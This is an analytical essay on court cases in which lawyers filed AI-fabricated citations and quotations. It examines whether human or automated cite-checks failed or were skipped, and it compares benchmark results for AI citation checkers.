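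In August Feldman submitted a reply brief that cited a nonexistent case, "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C." One of its two reporter citations leads to a criminal appeal and the other to a dispute over the definition of a pet store. This time he claimed to have checked by hand, listing every case in a spreadsheet and downloading each one from PACER, the federal courts' records system, to confirm the citations but not the substance. He also gave two incompatible accounts of a Google Scholar search for the case. Failla again found that he had taken the citation from AI and failed to verify it.

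Failla entered a default judgment on February 5, 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), so Affable lost the case without a decision on its defenses. She based the judgment on repeated false filings after clear warnings, and wrote that she did not oppose using AI for research and writing. The penalty was far heavier than any in Mata or Lexos, but it reflects Feldman's persistence and lack of candor more than how he checked his citations.

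### Noland v. Land of the Free

*Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California employment case, provides better evidence of a machine check because the lawyer's account was simple and damaging to himself. Amir Mostafavi told the California Court of Appeal that he had written the first drafts of his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The reply brief contained many more.

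Most of the cited cases were real. Mostafavi's brief quoted Schimmel v. Levin on the rule against repeated motions for summary judgment, although the decision never mentions summary judgment. It also quoted Heckert v. MacDonald on "frivolous litigation tactics", but the words "frivolous" and "tactics" do not appear in that opinion. Looking up the case numbers would have confirmed only that both cases exist, but a word search of either opinion would have shown in seconds that the quotation was false.

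Mostafavi said he had not known that AI often invents legal sources. The court believed him but fined him $10,000, holding that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation and cannot delegate this to software. Under that rule, a check by software alone never satisfies the lawyer's duty, however accurate the software is.

Mixon, the managing attorney of the court that decided the case, concludes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that "AI cannot verify AI". He writes that Claude, Gemini and Grok amplified the fabrications they were supposed to catch. The court's account of Mostafavi's explanation does not establish this, because it does not include what the other platforms reported. They may have approved the quotations, added new ones or produced warnings that he ignored. Only the first two would be failures of the tools. It is also unclear whether any of the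 tools had access to the opinions.

### The Westlaw Precision explanation

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* reproduces a statement in which a Louisiana lawyer blamed Westlaw Precision, a professional legal product that she called an AI-assisted research tool. She said she had "mistakenly verified" her authorities with it instead of Westlaw's standalone database, and that she now understood that Westlaw Precision could generate fictitious authorities.

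This is hard to accept because she wrote in the same statement that she had edited and finalized the document but "failed to independently verify every citation". Her search history might have settled the matter, but she said she could not supply it because the lawyer who had produced the citations was suspended from practice.

The case appears to be *Nora v. M & A Transport, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2025), which also involved a Louisiana lawyer and a motion to transfer. The judge ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to explain why she had not verified three citations and had misrepresented their origin. In a later 2025 opinion in another case, the same court described the outcome as a $1,000 sanction, a course on AI and a referral to the court's disciplinary committee. If the two accounts concern the same lawyer, the court punished her partly for what she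 said about the citations' origin, so her explanation is poor evidence that Westlaw's product approved a fake citation.

Even if she did use Westlaw Precision, the product's name does not show what kind of check she made. A lawyer may be able to use it both to search for a citation and to ask an AI assistant a legal question, which are different tests.

### A correction that nobody reread

In Brooks v. Lowe's, W. Paul Wilkins represented a man who said he had tripped over a security cable in a Lowe's store in Louisiana. Wilkins used Claude to write a brief and gave it to a law clerk, who discovered that some of the quotations were invented. He then told Claude about the errors and left it to correct them. Judge Jerry Edwards wrote that "Claude just made up more stuff", in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). Wilkins filed the second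 version without reviewing it.

Edwards (2026) had listed the errors a month earlier in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*. He became suspicious when he found that two decisions cited for a rule about earlier settlements and verdicts did not mention the subject. The page cited from one was about sanctions. He then checked other citations and found, in all, seven quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited for them. Some were close to the original. One had "policy" where the court had written "purpose", and another had "tortfeasor" in place of "defendant". All the decisions were real, so checking only that they existed would not have caught the errors.

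The clerk's discovery shows that a person who compares quotations with their sources can catch such errors, although nobody has reported how many the clerk missed. Claude then revised the quotations, and no person reviewed the version that was filed. Wilkins's account does not make clear whether Claude compared the new quotations with the opinions, which would count as a machine check, or only rewrote them, in which case the new text was never checked.

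Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000 on May 18, 2026. He praised Wilkins's candor but found it "difficult to fathom" how a lawyer who had just seen Claude invent quotations could trust it to repair them. Wilkins promised that "a human with a law degree" would make a final check of every citation and quotation. The timing matters because he already had a person checking, but before the last change to the text.

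According to Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (2026), the defendant, Lowe's, alleged that misquotation was a habit throughout the plaintiff's firm. One of the two lawyers facing sanctions asked the judge to disregard the allegation.

Editing software can cause the same problem even when nobody asks it to check or correct a citation. 404 Media quoted a lawyer in Washington, D.C., who took material from Lexis's AI product without double-checking it and then uploaded the brief to ProWritingAid, a style editor. The lawyer claimed not to know that quotations had been added or that one of the cases did not exist.

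### A database lookup and a model's opinion

"Checked with AI" can describe very different operations. In one, a program extracts each citation and looks it up in a database of decisions. The result then depends on what the database contains and hardly at all on the model's judgment. This lookup covers at most the first two steps of a cite-check.

A chatbot with no access to a database can only answer from its training, as ChatGPT did when Schwartz asked whether Varghese was real. A second chatbot may be less independent than it seems, because it was probably trained on similar text. If models invent case details because those details are rare in the training data, as Kalai and colleagues argue, the second chatbot is likely to have many of the same gaps.

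A more capable checker combines the two, using a model that looks up the citation, opens the decision and compares it with the brief. Developers use the word "agent" for a system that chooses and carries out a series of such steps. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught 58.2% of the false passages when it had only the text of a brief, and 84.4% when it worked as an agent that could search for the decisions and read them.

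The gap may be wider for fake cases in real filings. To create nonexistent cases, the researchers changed volume numbers, page numbers or reporter names to implausible values, which a model might recognize as odd without looking anything up. The fake cases in Mata and Wadsworth were meant to look like ordinary ones.

### How many errors automated checkers find

The figures for GPT-5 come from LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case decided. The researchers checked these on Westlaw and found only 42 correct. About a quarter of all the citations are false. The researchers tested the checkers on 390 of the texts.

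Recall is the share of false passages that a checker flags. The GPT-5 agent's recall was 84.4%, so it missed about one in six. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are false. The agent's precision was only 40.8%, which means that about six of every ten warnings were false alarms. The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For GPT-5, F1 is 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / 1.252, or 55.0%. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a checker cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

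The agent's success varied with the kind of error, and its weakest point was one that a lookup cannot cover either.

| Kind of error | Exposed by a database lookup? | Share found by the GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Yes, though a real case may also be missing from the database | Over 80% |
| Mismatched name | Yes, if somebody or something compares the names | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | No | 52.8% |
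| Misquotation | No | 95.2% |
| Misstated holding | No | 83.2% |

The result for misquotations is striking because the planted errors change only a word or two, much like "policy" and "purpose" in Brooks. An agent with access to the opinions would probably have flagged most of the false quotations in Brooks and Noland. Mixon's rule that AI cannot verify AI is reasonable advice for a lawyer with a chatbot, but it is too strong as a general claim about the technology.

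These rates also bear on Feldman's account. If a checker finds 80% of nonexistent cases and each miss is independent, the chance that it would miss all of a set of 14 is 0.2^14, or less than one in a billion. Misses are not independent, because a tool that never consults a database could miss every fake for the same reason. Still, 14 nonexistent cases are hard to reconcile with a review that included a working lookup. Either the tools made no such lookup, or Feldman ignored the results, or the review did not happen as he described it. Nobody has run this benchmark on the versions of vLex and Paxton AI that he said he used.

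Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result on wrong pages largely to missing data, since many free copies of decisions lack the official page numbers. That is only part of the explanation, because models also have trouble with wrong pages when they don't have to find the page themselves. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), Verma gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim in a court opinion or brief. He altered real citations by replacing the case or changing only the page number. The models noticed an unrelated case at least 93% of the time, but did much worse when only the page was wrong.

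| Model | Wrong pages caught (court opinions / briefs) | Correct citations flagged (court opinions / briefs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% / 79.6% | 34.9% / 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% / 77.0% | 11.6% / 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 59.8% / 82.0% | 13.1% / 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% / 54.0% | 4.1% / 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% / 82.7% | 11.0% / 11.9% |

Verma found that models often accepted a page because it was about the right topic, even when it did not support the claim. A hurried person could make the same mistake. Explicitly telling the models to check that the cited page supported the claim raised the share of wrong pages they caught by 7 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model and document type, but also produced more false alarms.

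Some of the apparent misses may not be errors. Verma had three legal analysts label a small sample without seeing the expected answers, and their labels matched those answers 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. A changed page number can still lead to a page that supports the claim, so even a perfect checker might not score 100%.

Newer models have not improved on every measure. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5 on both sets of documents. The best F1 score on LePhantomCite is now 68.8%, from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Claude Opus 4.8. It raised fewer false alarms than the GPT-5 agent, with a much higher precision of 76.1%, but its recall was only 62.8%, so it missed more than a third of the false passages. Models newer than these may do better.

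### What false alarms mean for a lawyer

A lawyer who receives ten warnings from the GPT-5 agent can expect about four real errors and six correct passages. Somebody has to open the authorities to tell them apart. Lucio estimates that a full check takes seven to ten minutes, so the six false alarms would take about an hour at most. That is a modest amount of time to spend on false alarms in order to find four errors, provided the lawyer keeps checking warnings after the first few turn out to be wrong.

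In a typical careful brief, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms, because a smaller share of the citations are wrong than in the benchmark. A brief might have 60 citations, two of which give the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag about seven of the 58 correct citations and usually catch at least one of the two errors. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag only about three correct citations, but on average it would miss one of the two errors.

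F1 gives equal weight to false alarms and missed errors, but their consequences for a lawyer are very different. Rechecking a correct citation takes minutes, while a missed fabrication can lead to a fine or removal from the case. The GPT-5 agent may therefore be the better assistant despite its lower score. But low precision is more dangerous for a lawyer who lets the tool rewrite whatever it flags, as Wilkins did, because most of the passages it changes may have been correct.

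Some false alarms come from gaps in the CourtListener database, which returned nothing for 132 of the genuine citations used for testing. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof that a citation was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the rest through other sources. A few warnings about supposedly clean text were correct, because the agents found more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs.

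The absence of a warning can also mislead. The researchers limited each agent to 30 steps per excerpt, and GPT-5 reached that limit on 29.5% of the test excerpts. They examined the errors it missed for three of the five kinds of error. Of these misses, 36.7% occurred because it reached the limit before verifying the citation, and another 30.6% came from failures such as stopping early or overlooking part of a citation. In those cases the agent had often not finished the comparison, but a lawyer who saw only a list of warnings might assume the citation had been verified.

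This problem would probably be worse for a whole brief. The excerpts contain a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000. A lawyer can tell a citation that passed from one the tool never reached only if the tool also reports which decisions it opened and what it compared.

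## Human checks that took place and missed the error

Commentators often say that fabricated citations got past a reviewer. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the legal writer Ken Crutchfield on errors that "made it through a review process and into court filings". That phrase could describe either a failed review or a skipped one. Classifying such a case requires knowing who checked the filing, what they opened and whether the error was visible there.

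### Concord v. Anthropic

The best-documented candidate for a failed check involves a citation to a statistics article rather than a court decision. Music publishers had sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over song lyrics, and by May 2025 the two sides were arguing about how large a sample of Claude's prompts and outputs Anthropic had to hand over. In a written declaration, Anthropic's expert, Ms. Chen, proposed a 25% margin of error and cited an article in *The American Statistician* in a footnote as support. At a hearing on May 13, the publishers' lawyers told the magistrate judge that the article did not exist and that its supposed authors had never worked together.

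The footnote cited a real article but gave the wrong title and authors. Dukanovic (2025) explained the error under penalty of perjury in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. She was an associate at Latham & Watkins, Anthropic's law firm. A colleague had found the article, "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events" by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, through a Google search. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors.

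Latham's team then checked the citation by hand. According to Dukanovic, the reviewers clicked the link, read the article, confirmed that it supported Chen's statement and corrected the volume and page numbers. They missed the false title and authors, as well as two smaller errors that the formatting had introduced. In one footnote, the title "Computing Necessary Sample Size" became "Sample Size Estimation", and in another, Windward Environmental LLC became "Lower Windward Environmental LLC".

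An article's title and authors normally appear at the top of its first page, so a reviewer needed no expertise to see that the footnote was wrong. The reviewers checked the article's content, volume and page numbers, but it is unclear whether anyone compared the title in the footnote with the one on the page. If nobody did, this was a partial check. Failed review seems the better description, because the team was checking the citation itself, had the article open, and corrected numbers in the same footnote entry as the false title. Dukanovic wrote that they "did not notice" the error, which suggests a lapse of attention rather than a decision not to check the title. She did not identify the reviewers or describe their instructions.

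In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (Northern District of California, 2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination." She wrote that it was not clear how a completely changed title could have escaped a human cite-check, but she did not find that the check never happened. She accepted that a person had found the article and that the link worked, and considered the matter serious but less grave than it had first appeared. She struck the paragraph of Chen's declaration that relied on the article and counted the episode against the credibility of the rest of the declaration.

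In Concord Music's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers' lawyers questioned how Claude could have received the article's details and completely ignored them. Claude may never have opened the link. A model with only a web address would have to guess the title and authors, and its guess would look plausible for the reasons that Kalai and colleagues describe. Dukanovic did not explain what Claude had been able to read.

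Her account also comes from the firm whose conduct was in question, and admitting that several people missed an obvious error is less damaging than admitting that nobody looked. Her statement that the reviewers corrected the volume and page numbers does have some support. Those numbers were right in the filed version, but she credited Claude only with the correct journal, year and link.

If the account is true, the reviewers did well on the question that mattered most to the argument. For rare events, McGrath and Burke suggest a margin of error of 10% to 50% of the quantity measured, and Chen's 25% falls within that range. People concentrating on whether a source supports a claim may pay little attention to its title, so missing a wrong title is poor evidence that these reviewers would have missed a misstated holding.

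### The Sullivan & Cromwell letter

Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, gave a much vaguer account a year later. It represented the provisional liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, who had asked a bankruptcy court for emergency relief on April 9, 2026. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner alerted the firm to errors in its motion. On April 18 Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, apologized to the judge in a letter filed in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) and attached corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion.

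The corrections vary widely in seriousness. Many only change a page number. One changes the volume and year in the citation to *In re Soundview Elite*. In another, the firm replaced a quotation attributed to *In re Team Systems International* with different words from another page of that decision.

Dietderich wrote that the firm's policies on AI "were not followed". Those policies require lawyers to verify a tool's output independently, so his statement implies that whoever used the tool had not done so. He also wrote that the firm had general policies for reviewing legal citations, and that "this review process did not identify" the AI errors or some others that appeared to be at least partly manual. Of the two statements, only the second might describe a failed review.

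But Dietderich did not write that any reviewer had opened the cited authorities. He did not name a reviewer or say whether the review came before or after the AI-generated text went into the motion. His sentence would be accurate if somebody had compared every quotation with its source and missed the differences, if somebody had corrected only the citation format, or if the review had not covered this motion.

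The number of errors suggests that nobody made a full comparison. A reviewer who searched the cited page of *Team Systems* for the quoted words would not have found them. But in *Concord*, people who checked with the article open apparently missed an equally visible error, so the inference that nobody made a full comparison calls for caution.

The firm also reread its other filings in the case and found mistakes that it did not attribute to AI. It corrected the titles of a United Nations report and an Amnesty International report, which were errors similar to the wrong title that Latham's reviewers had missed. If the firm was right about the cause, its ordinary review had also failed to catch human errors.

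Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* adds no detail about the review, and the firm does not appear to have published a fuller account since. Law360 also mentions an apology earlier in 2026 in a proposed class action against Amazon. The plaintiffs' lawyers blamed the error on an attorney at Just Food Law who used generative AI and on co-counsel at Boies Schiller who failed to catch it. Like Dietderich's letter, their explanation gives no detail about the review.

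### Lacey v. State Farm

*Lacey v. State Farm* is a less striking failure of human review than it first appears. A judge's appointee questioned two citations in a brief, and the lawyers sent a corrected version the same day that still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Their sworn statements show that they had corrected only the two citations he asked about.

The case was an insurance dispute in the federal court in Los Angeles. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle part of the case. In April 2025 he asked both sides for briefs about documents that State Farm wanted to keep confidential. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published his sanctions order with declarations from three of the plaintiff's lawyers.

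Trent Copeland, of the firm Ellis George, prepared an outline using CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. He sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates without telling them he had used AI. Keian Vahedy, an associate there, drafted the brief. He checked on Westlaw that the cases he had found himself were valid and supported the points they were cited for, but he did not check those from Copeland's outline because he believed somebody already had. Copeland assumed the people drafting the brief would check them. Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, presumed that cite-checking would be part of the final preparation, which Copeland's firm had taken on. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

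Wilner received the brief around noon on April 14. Shortly after four, he emailed the lawyers that he could not find a quotation attributed to *National Steel Products* or a case called *Booth v. Allstate*. Copeland sent his colleagues replacements for both, and Vahedy confirmed that the replacement text was accurate. The revised brief arrived at about six. Keech explained that he had been confident the problem was "most likely limited to the issues identified by the Court" and had attributed it to trouble formatting and uploading the document. None of the three lawyers described rechecking the rest of the brief that afternoon.

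Lack of time may have contributed to the missed error. Lucio estimates that a complete check takes seven to ten minutes per citation, so one person would have needed three to four and a half hours to check all 27. Several lawyers could have shared the work, but nothing in the declarations suggests that they considered it.

All three lawyers personally reviewed every citation in the brief, but only after Wilner ordered them to show cause on April 15 and required Copeland or Keech to do such a review. They listed ten citations that needed correction, including a second nonexistent case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, and false quotations from *Aetna* and *Lipton*. They had twice let these errors through, and found them when they compared the brief with its sources. By then they knew that the brief contained fabrications and that their own reputations were at risk, so this doesn't show how well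 they would do in a routine check.

The two replacement citations fit the description of failed review better than anything in the original brief, because Vahedy did check them. Wilner found that the new quotation from *National Steel* was genuine but appeared on page 483, while the brief still cited page 489. Vahedy had confirmed the words but apparently not the page, so this was a partial check. When the three lawyers later reviewed everything, they all gave the page as 477. Unless the passage appears on both pages, either their check or Wilner's was wrong.

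The revised brief replaced *Booth* with an Arizona Supreme Court decision, which it cited for the statement that "California courts are especially skeptical" of certain claims. Wilner acknowledged that the Arizona court may have relied partly on California law. Vahedy might have read the decision and accepted a poor fit, or confirmed only the text in parentheses. He did not say where either replacement citation came from, so even a clear failure of review here would not necessarily be a failure to detect AI output.

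eDiscovery Today's *Automation Bias is Happening. How Do We Stop It?* uses *Lacey* as an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system even against contrary evidence. That could describe Copeland, who believed that his AI-assisted notes reflected current law. It does not fit Keech and Vahedy, who did not know that a machine had produced any of the citations. They trusted a senior colleague, as the signers in *Johnson* did.

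Wilner struck the plaintiff's briefs on the issue and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, but declined to punish any lawyer individually. He considered the resubmission of a defective brief perhaps the most serious lapse, because by then the lawyers had a warning and a chance to fix the problem.

### Checking the case but not the quotation

In *Doe v. University of North Carolina System*, a federal case in North Carolina, the plaintiff's lawyers, Rob Wilder and Fred DeVore, filed five documents with citation errors. To make amends, they wrote an article for the state bar's journal. In it, Wilder said he had taken several quotations from a commercial legal research program and had "checked the cases but not the quotes."

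Reason's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI-Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely Satisfy Judge* reproduces the chief judge's response, which objects to Wilder's claim that the cases were "correct". In the judge's view, nobody has checked a case until they have verified that it contains the quotation or supports the point, and an inquiry that leaves out the quotations "is never reasonable under the circumstances". This makes sense as a rule for lawyers, since a court is misled whether the check failed or never happened. But it treats Wilder like a lawyer who never looked, although his check would have exposed an invented case.

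His description is still incomplete, because "checked the cases" could mean that he typed the numbers into a database or that he read the decisions for their general sense. DeVore skipped the review. Two consulting lawyers had sent him several paragraphs with quotations and citations, and he put them into his brief without verifying them.

In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit condemned partial checks in general terms, although the lawyers in that case had checked even less. The law firm Steptoe quotes the court's warning against confirming that citations are real and "roughly on point" and then deciding to "call it a day". The judges wrote that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason".

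Mike Sethi and William Rounds practiced immigration law in California. Their firm had unlicensed law graduates write the legal arguments in its briefs. It banned AI and told the writers to check their own citations, and the two lawyers admitted that they did not normally vet them. Varona (2026), in *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*, reports that the court called this admission an "extraordinary confession". Their opening brief in an asylum case cited two nonexistent decisions, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed false quotations to two real ones. No licensed lawyer had read the cases, so Sethi and Rounds skipped their review, but nobody has established what the writer checked.

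Rounds discovered the two invented cases himself while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then asked the court to correct "typographical errors" by substituting real decisions with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, but he did not correct the two false quotations. Neither substitute supported the brief. The brief had cited "Lay" for a rule about affidavits, and Sethi's correction changed "affidavits" to "corroboration". The judges suspected that he had realized *Lai* does not mention affidavits. If so, somebody had read *Lai* closely enough to notice that mismatch, but the correction still cited it, even though it also does not discuss the weight of evidence from absent witnesses.

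That would be a failed review if the lawyers believed, as they later claimed, that the substitutes gave at least marginal support. But the Ninth Circuit found that they had repeatedly made false statements knowingly or recklessly, and suspended both for six months. There is also no sign that AI chose the substitutes, so the lawyers may have been defending a bad citation rather than misled by AI.

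In *United States v. Farris* (2026), Steven Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his sentence for drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to produce a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours, but he did not make clear whether he had opened the cases it cited. The Sixth Circuit identified three false quotations in the brief, one attributed to the federal sentencing guidelines and two to real decisions whose holdings the brief also misstated. The brief claimed that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed an increase in a sentence, when the court had upheld it.

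The judges had ordered Howe to describe how he cite-checked the briefs, but their opinion reports only his admission that he failed to "adequately review and verify" the draft. That wording doesn't rule out a partial check, perhaps of the case numbers. He most likely spent the six hours on the text of the brief and never opened *Washington*, since it is hard to see how he could have read the decision and kept the claim that the court ruled the other way.

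### From invented cases to false quotations

All the authorities in Howe's brief were real. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026) observed that AI errors often take the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases", which it considered harder to recognize than fake cases. *Fletcher* was probably another case of skipped review. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) reports that the lawyer had relied on AI for much or all of a reply brief without verifying it. According to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026), the brief contained 21 errors and the court found her explanations evasive and misleading.

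The Fifth Circuit was giving its impression, not a count of cases, and the filings described so far fit it loosely. The false authorities in *Mata* in 2023 and *Wadsworth* in January 2025 were mostly invented decisions, while those in *Lexos*, *Noland*, *Brooks* and *Farris* were mostly or entirely real decisions with false contents attributed to them. But Feldman's brief in *Flycatcher*, from June 2025, cited 14 nonexistent cases, and *LNU* has both kinds of error.

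Better models are one plausible cause of a shift in the mix of errors that reaches judges, since Liu and colleagues found far fewer invented cases in the output of recent models than in that of the earliest ones. Another is that more lawyers may be running a quick lookup before filing, which would remove invented cases but leave false quotations in place. The mix would then change even if the models' mistakes stayed the same.

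The Ninth Circuit argued in *LNU* that the subtler errors may be more dangerous in the long run, because finding them often takes close analysis of the source. Some are obvious once a person reads the cited decision, such as a claim about a subject the court never discussed. Others are hard to distinguish from a human's poor legal reasoning.

The reply brief in *LNU* contains an error that could survive a real comparison with the cited decision. It quoted *Bandari v. INS* as holding that an asylum applicant's "failure to remember non-material details" cannot form the basis of an adverse credibility finding. The second half of that sentence is in the decision, one page earlier than the brief indicated, but the first half is not. The court had written about a minor inconsistency in identifying where the persecution took place. A checker who searched for the final words would find them in a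 passage on the same general subject and could easily approve the quotation.

For this reason, the shift could raise the share of failed reviews among the errors that reach a court. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose AI tools put 100 false citations into draft briefs. Lawyers don't check 20 of them, look up only the case name and number for 50, and compare the other 30 fully with the source. Suppose also that any lookup catches an invented case and that a full comparison catches 90% of false quotations.

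| If all 100 errors are | Skipped reviews | Partial checks | Failed reviews | Errors filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| False quotations in real cases | 20 | 50 | 3 | 73 |

Failed reviews go from none to about 4% of the errors filed, and partial checks from none to more than two-thirds, although the lawyers work exactly as before. If a full comparison caught only half of the false quotations, 15 would get through and failed reviews would make up about 18%. The result depends heavily on how many lawyers stop after the lookup, which nobody knows. But unless nearly all of them go on to read the decision, a shift towards subtler errors should produce many more cases like Wilder's than cases in which somebody compared the quotation with the decision and missed the error.

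### How many remain failed reviews

Applying the test to each false element gives the following result.

| Filing | What a person checked | What was false | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord* | The article's content, volume and pages | Title and authors | Failed review |
| *Prince Global* | Unknown | Quotations, volumes and pages | Cannot be classified |
| *Lacey*, original brief | The cases that Vahedy had found | Cases and quotations from the AI outline | Skipped review |
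| *Lacey*, replacement for *National Steel* | The quoted words | Page number | Partial check |
| *Lacey*, replacement for *Booth* | Text in parentheses, perhaps more | Possibly the fit with a claim about California | Uncertain |
| *Doe*, Wilder's quotations | The cases | Quotations | Partial check |
| *Doe*, DeVore's additions | Nothing | Quotations and citations | Skipped review |
| *LNU*, opening brief | Nothing, by the lawyers | Two cases and two quotations | Skipped review |
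| *LNU*, substitute cases | Apparently part of *Lai* | Holdings | Failed review only if the lawyers were honest |
| *Farris* | The draft; possibly the case numbers | Quotations and holdings | Probably skipped review |
| *Fletcher* | Apparently nothing | Quotations and statements of law | Probably skipped review |

Under the strict test, only *Concord* still counts as a failed review of AI output. Even that classification assumes that the manual check was an attempt to compare the whole citation, including the title, and that the declaration, which puzzled the judge, is true. If the test required proof that somebody compared the two titles, no case would count.

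## What opposing lawyers, clerks and judges caught or missed

Opposing lawyers have to answer a filing, and a judge and law clerks have to decide whether its arguments are sound. They see the same false citations as the lawyers who prepared the filing but had no part in writing it, so their conduct is a second source of evidence about whether people check citations and what they notice when they do.

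### How readers find a false citation

A fabricated citation is usually discovered when someone searches for the case and cannot find it. 404 Media's *Lawyers Caught Citing AI-Hallucinated Cases Call It a Cautionary Tale* reports that the court in Wadsworth said the cases were "not identifiable by their Westlaw cite" and that it could not find the Wyoming ones by name either. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes a similar search for "Berg v. Knox Cnty., TN, 2024 WL 2012345". Searching for the number found nothing, and the only documents on Westlaw that cited a Sixth Circuit decision of that name were briefs by Whiting, the lawyer who relied on it. Orders like these attribute the search to "the Court", so it is unclear whether a judge or a clerk ran it.

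Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often find the fake citations first, and judges sometimes do. Opponents have good reasons to look, since a fake discredits the other side and a court may make the offending lawyer pay for the work of exposing it. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes several such awards, including just over $8,000 in fees from the Oregon court in Williams v. Honl. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* covers a foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyers found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The other side blamed formatting errors and filed more fakes, for a total of 23.

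Some judges have found fake cases only because they wanted to use them. Judge Laurie Miller of Hennepin County, Minnesota, found the nonexistent cases in Nuvola v. Wright after the hearing, when she looked up the key authorities to decide whether she agreed with the lawyers' reading. Michael Wilner, the special master in Lacey, wrote that he had been "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities in the brief and looked them up to learn more. In the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Judge Slams Lawyers For 'Bogus AI-Generated Research'* (2025), he added that he had almost put them into a judicial order.

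Neither of them was looking for fabrications, so both might have missed a fake citation for a point that seemed uncontroversial, as in Johnson and Park v. Kim. Opposing lawyers also have little reason to read cases cited for such points. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) points out that even an automated check costs the client money, because a lawyer must confirm that each flagged error is more than a typo and then write it up. In ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee says that lawyers may in the past have double-checked only those of an opponent's citations that "seemed off or questionable".

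### Opponents who said nothing

Judges have begun to ask opposing lawyers why they did not report fake citations. In Landberg v. City of New York, a woman who tripped on loose sidewalk bricks sued the city and the adjoining property's owner. While preparing for the oral argument of May 20, 2026, the appellate judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases in her lawyer's brief and ten others that it seemed to misrepresent. Neither defendant had mentioned any of them.

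404 Media's *Watch These Judges Rip Into Lawyers For Citing Cases That Don't Exist* quotes the exchanges that followed. Justice Hector LaSalle asked Ross Friscia, the property owner's lawyer, why he had not raised the errors. Friscia replied that he "didn't notice in particular" that one of the legal principles was wrong. He also promised to check "every single case" in future, even those cited for general principles. That promise implies that he had not done so this time, although his first answer alone could also describe a lawyer who had read the case and missed the problem. Elizabeth Freedman, for the city, said she had read all the briefs but "didn't focus on it, because it was not our issue".

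Both lawyers had read the brief, but neither claimed to have opened the cases, so these were skipped reviews by the test used for the filings. The lawyers were answering on the spot and had less time to polish an account than someone replying in writing to an order to show cause, although they were also under pressure to apologize. The opposing lawyer in Nuvola admitted outright that he had not reviewed the cases his opponent cited.

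Other judges have criticized an opponent's silence without establishing the reason for it. In Elizondo v. City of Laredo and Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District, the judges wrote that the defendant "could have flagged" the false citations, which leaves open whether its lawyers had checked them. In Perez-Castillo v. Blanche, about half of the cases in a brief either did not exist or were not the Seventh Circuit decisions the brief claimed. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed, and suggested that it could have been more diligent.

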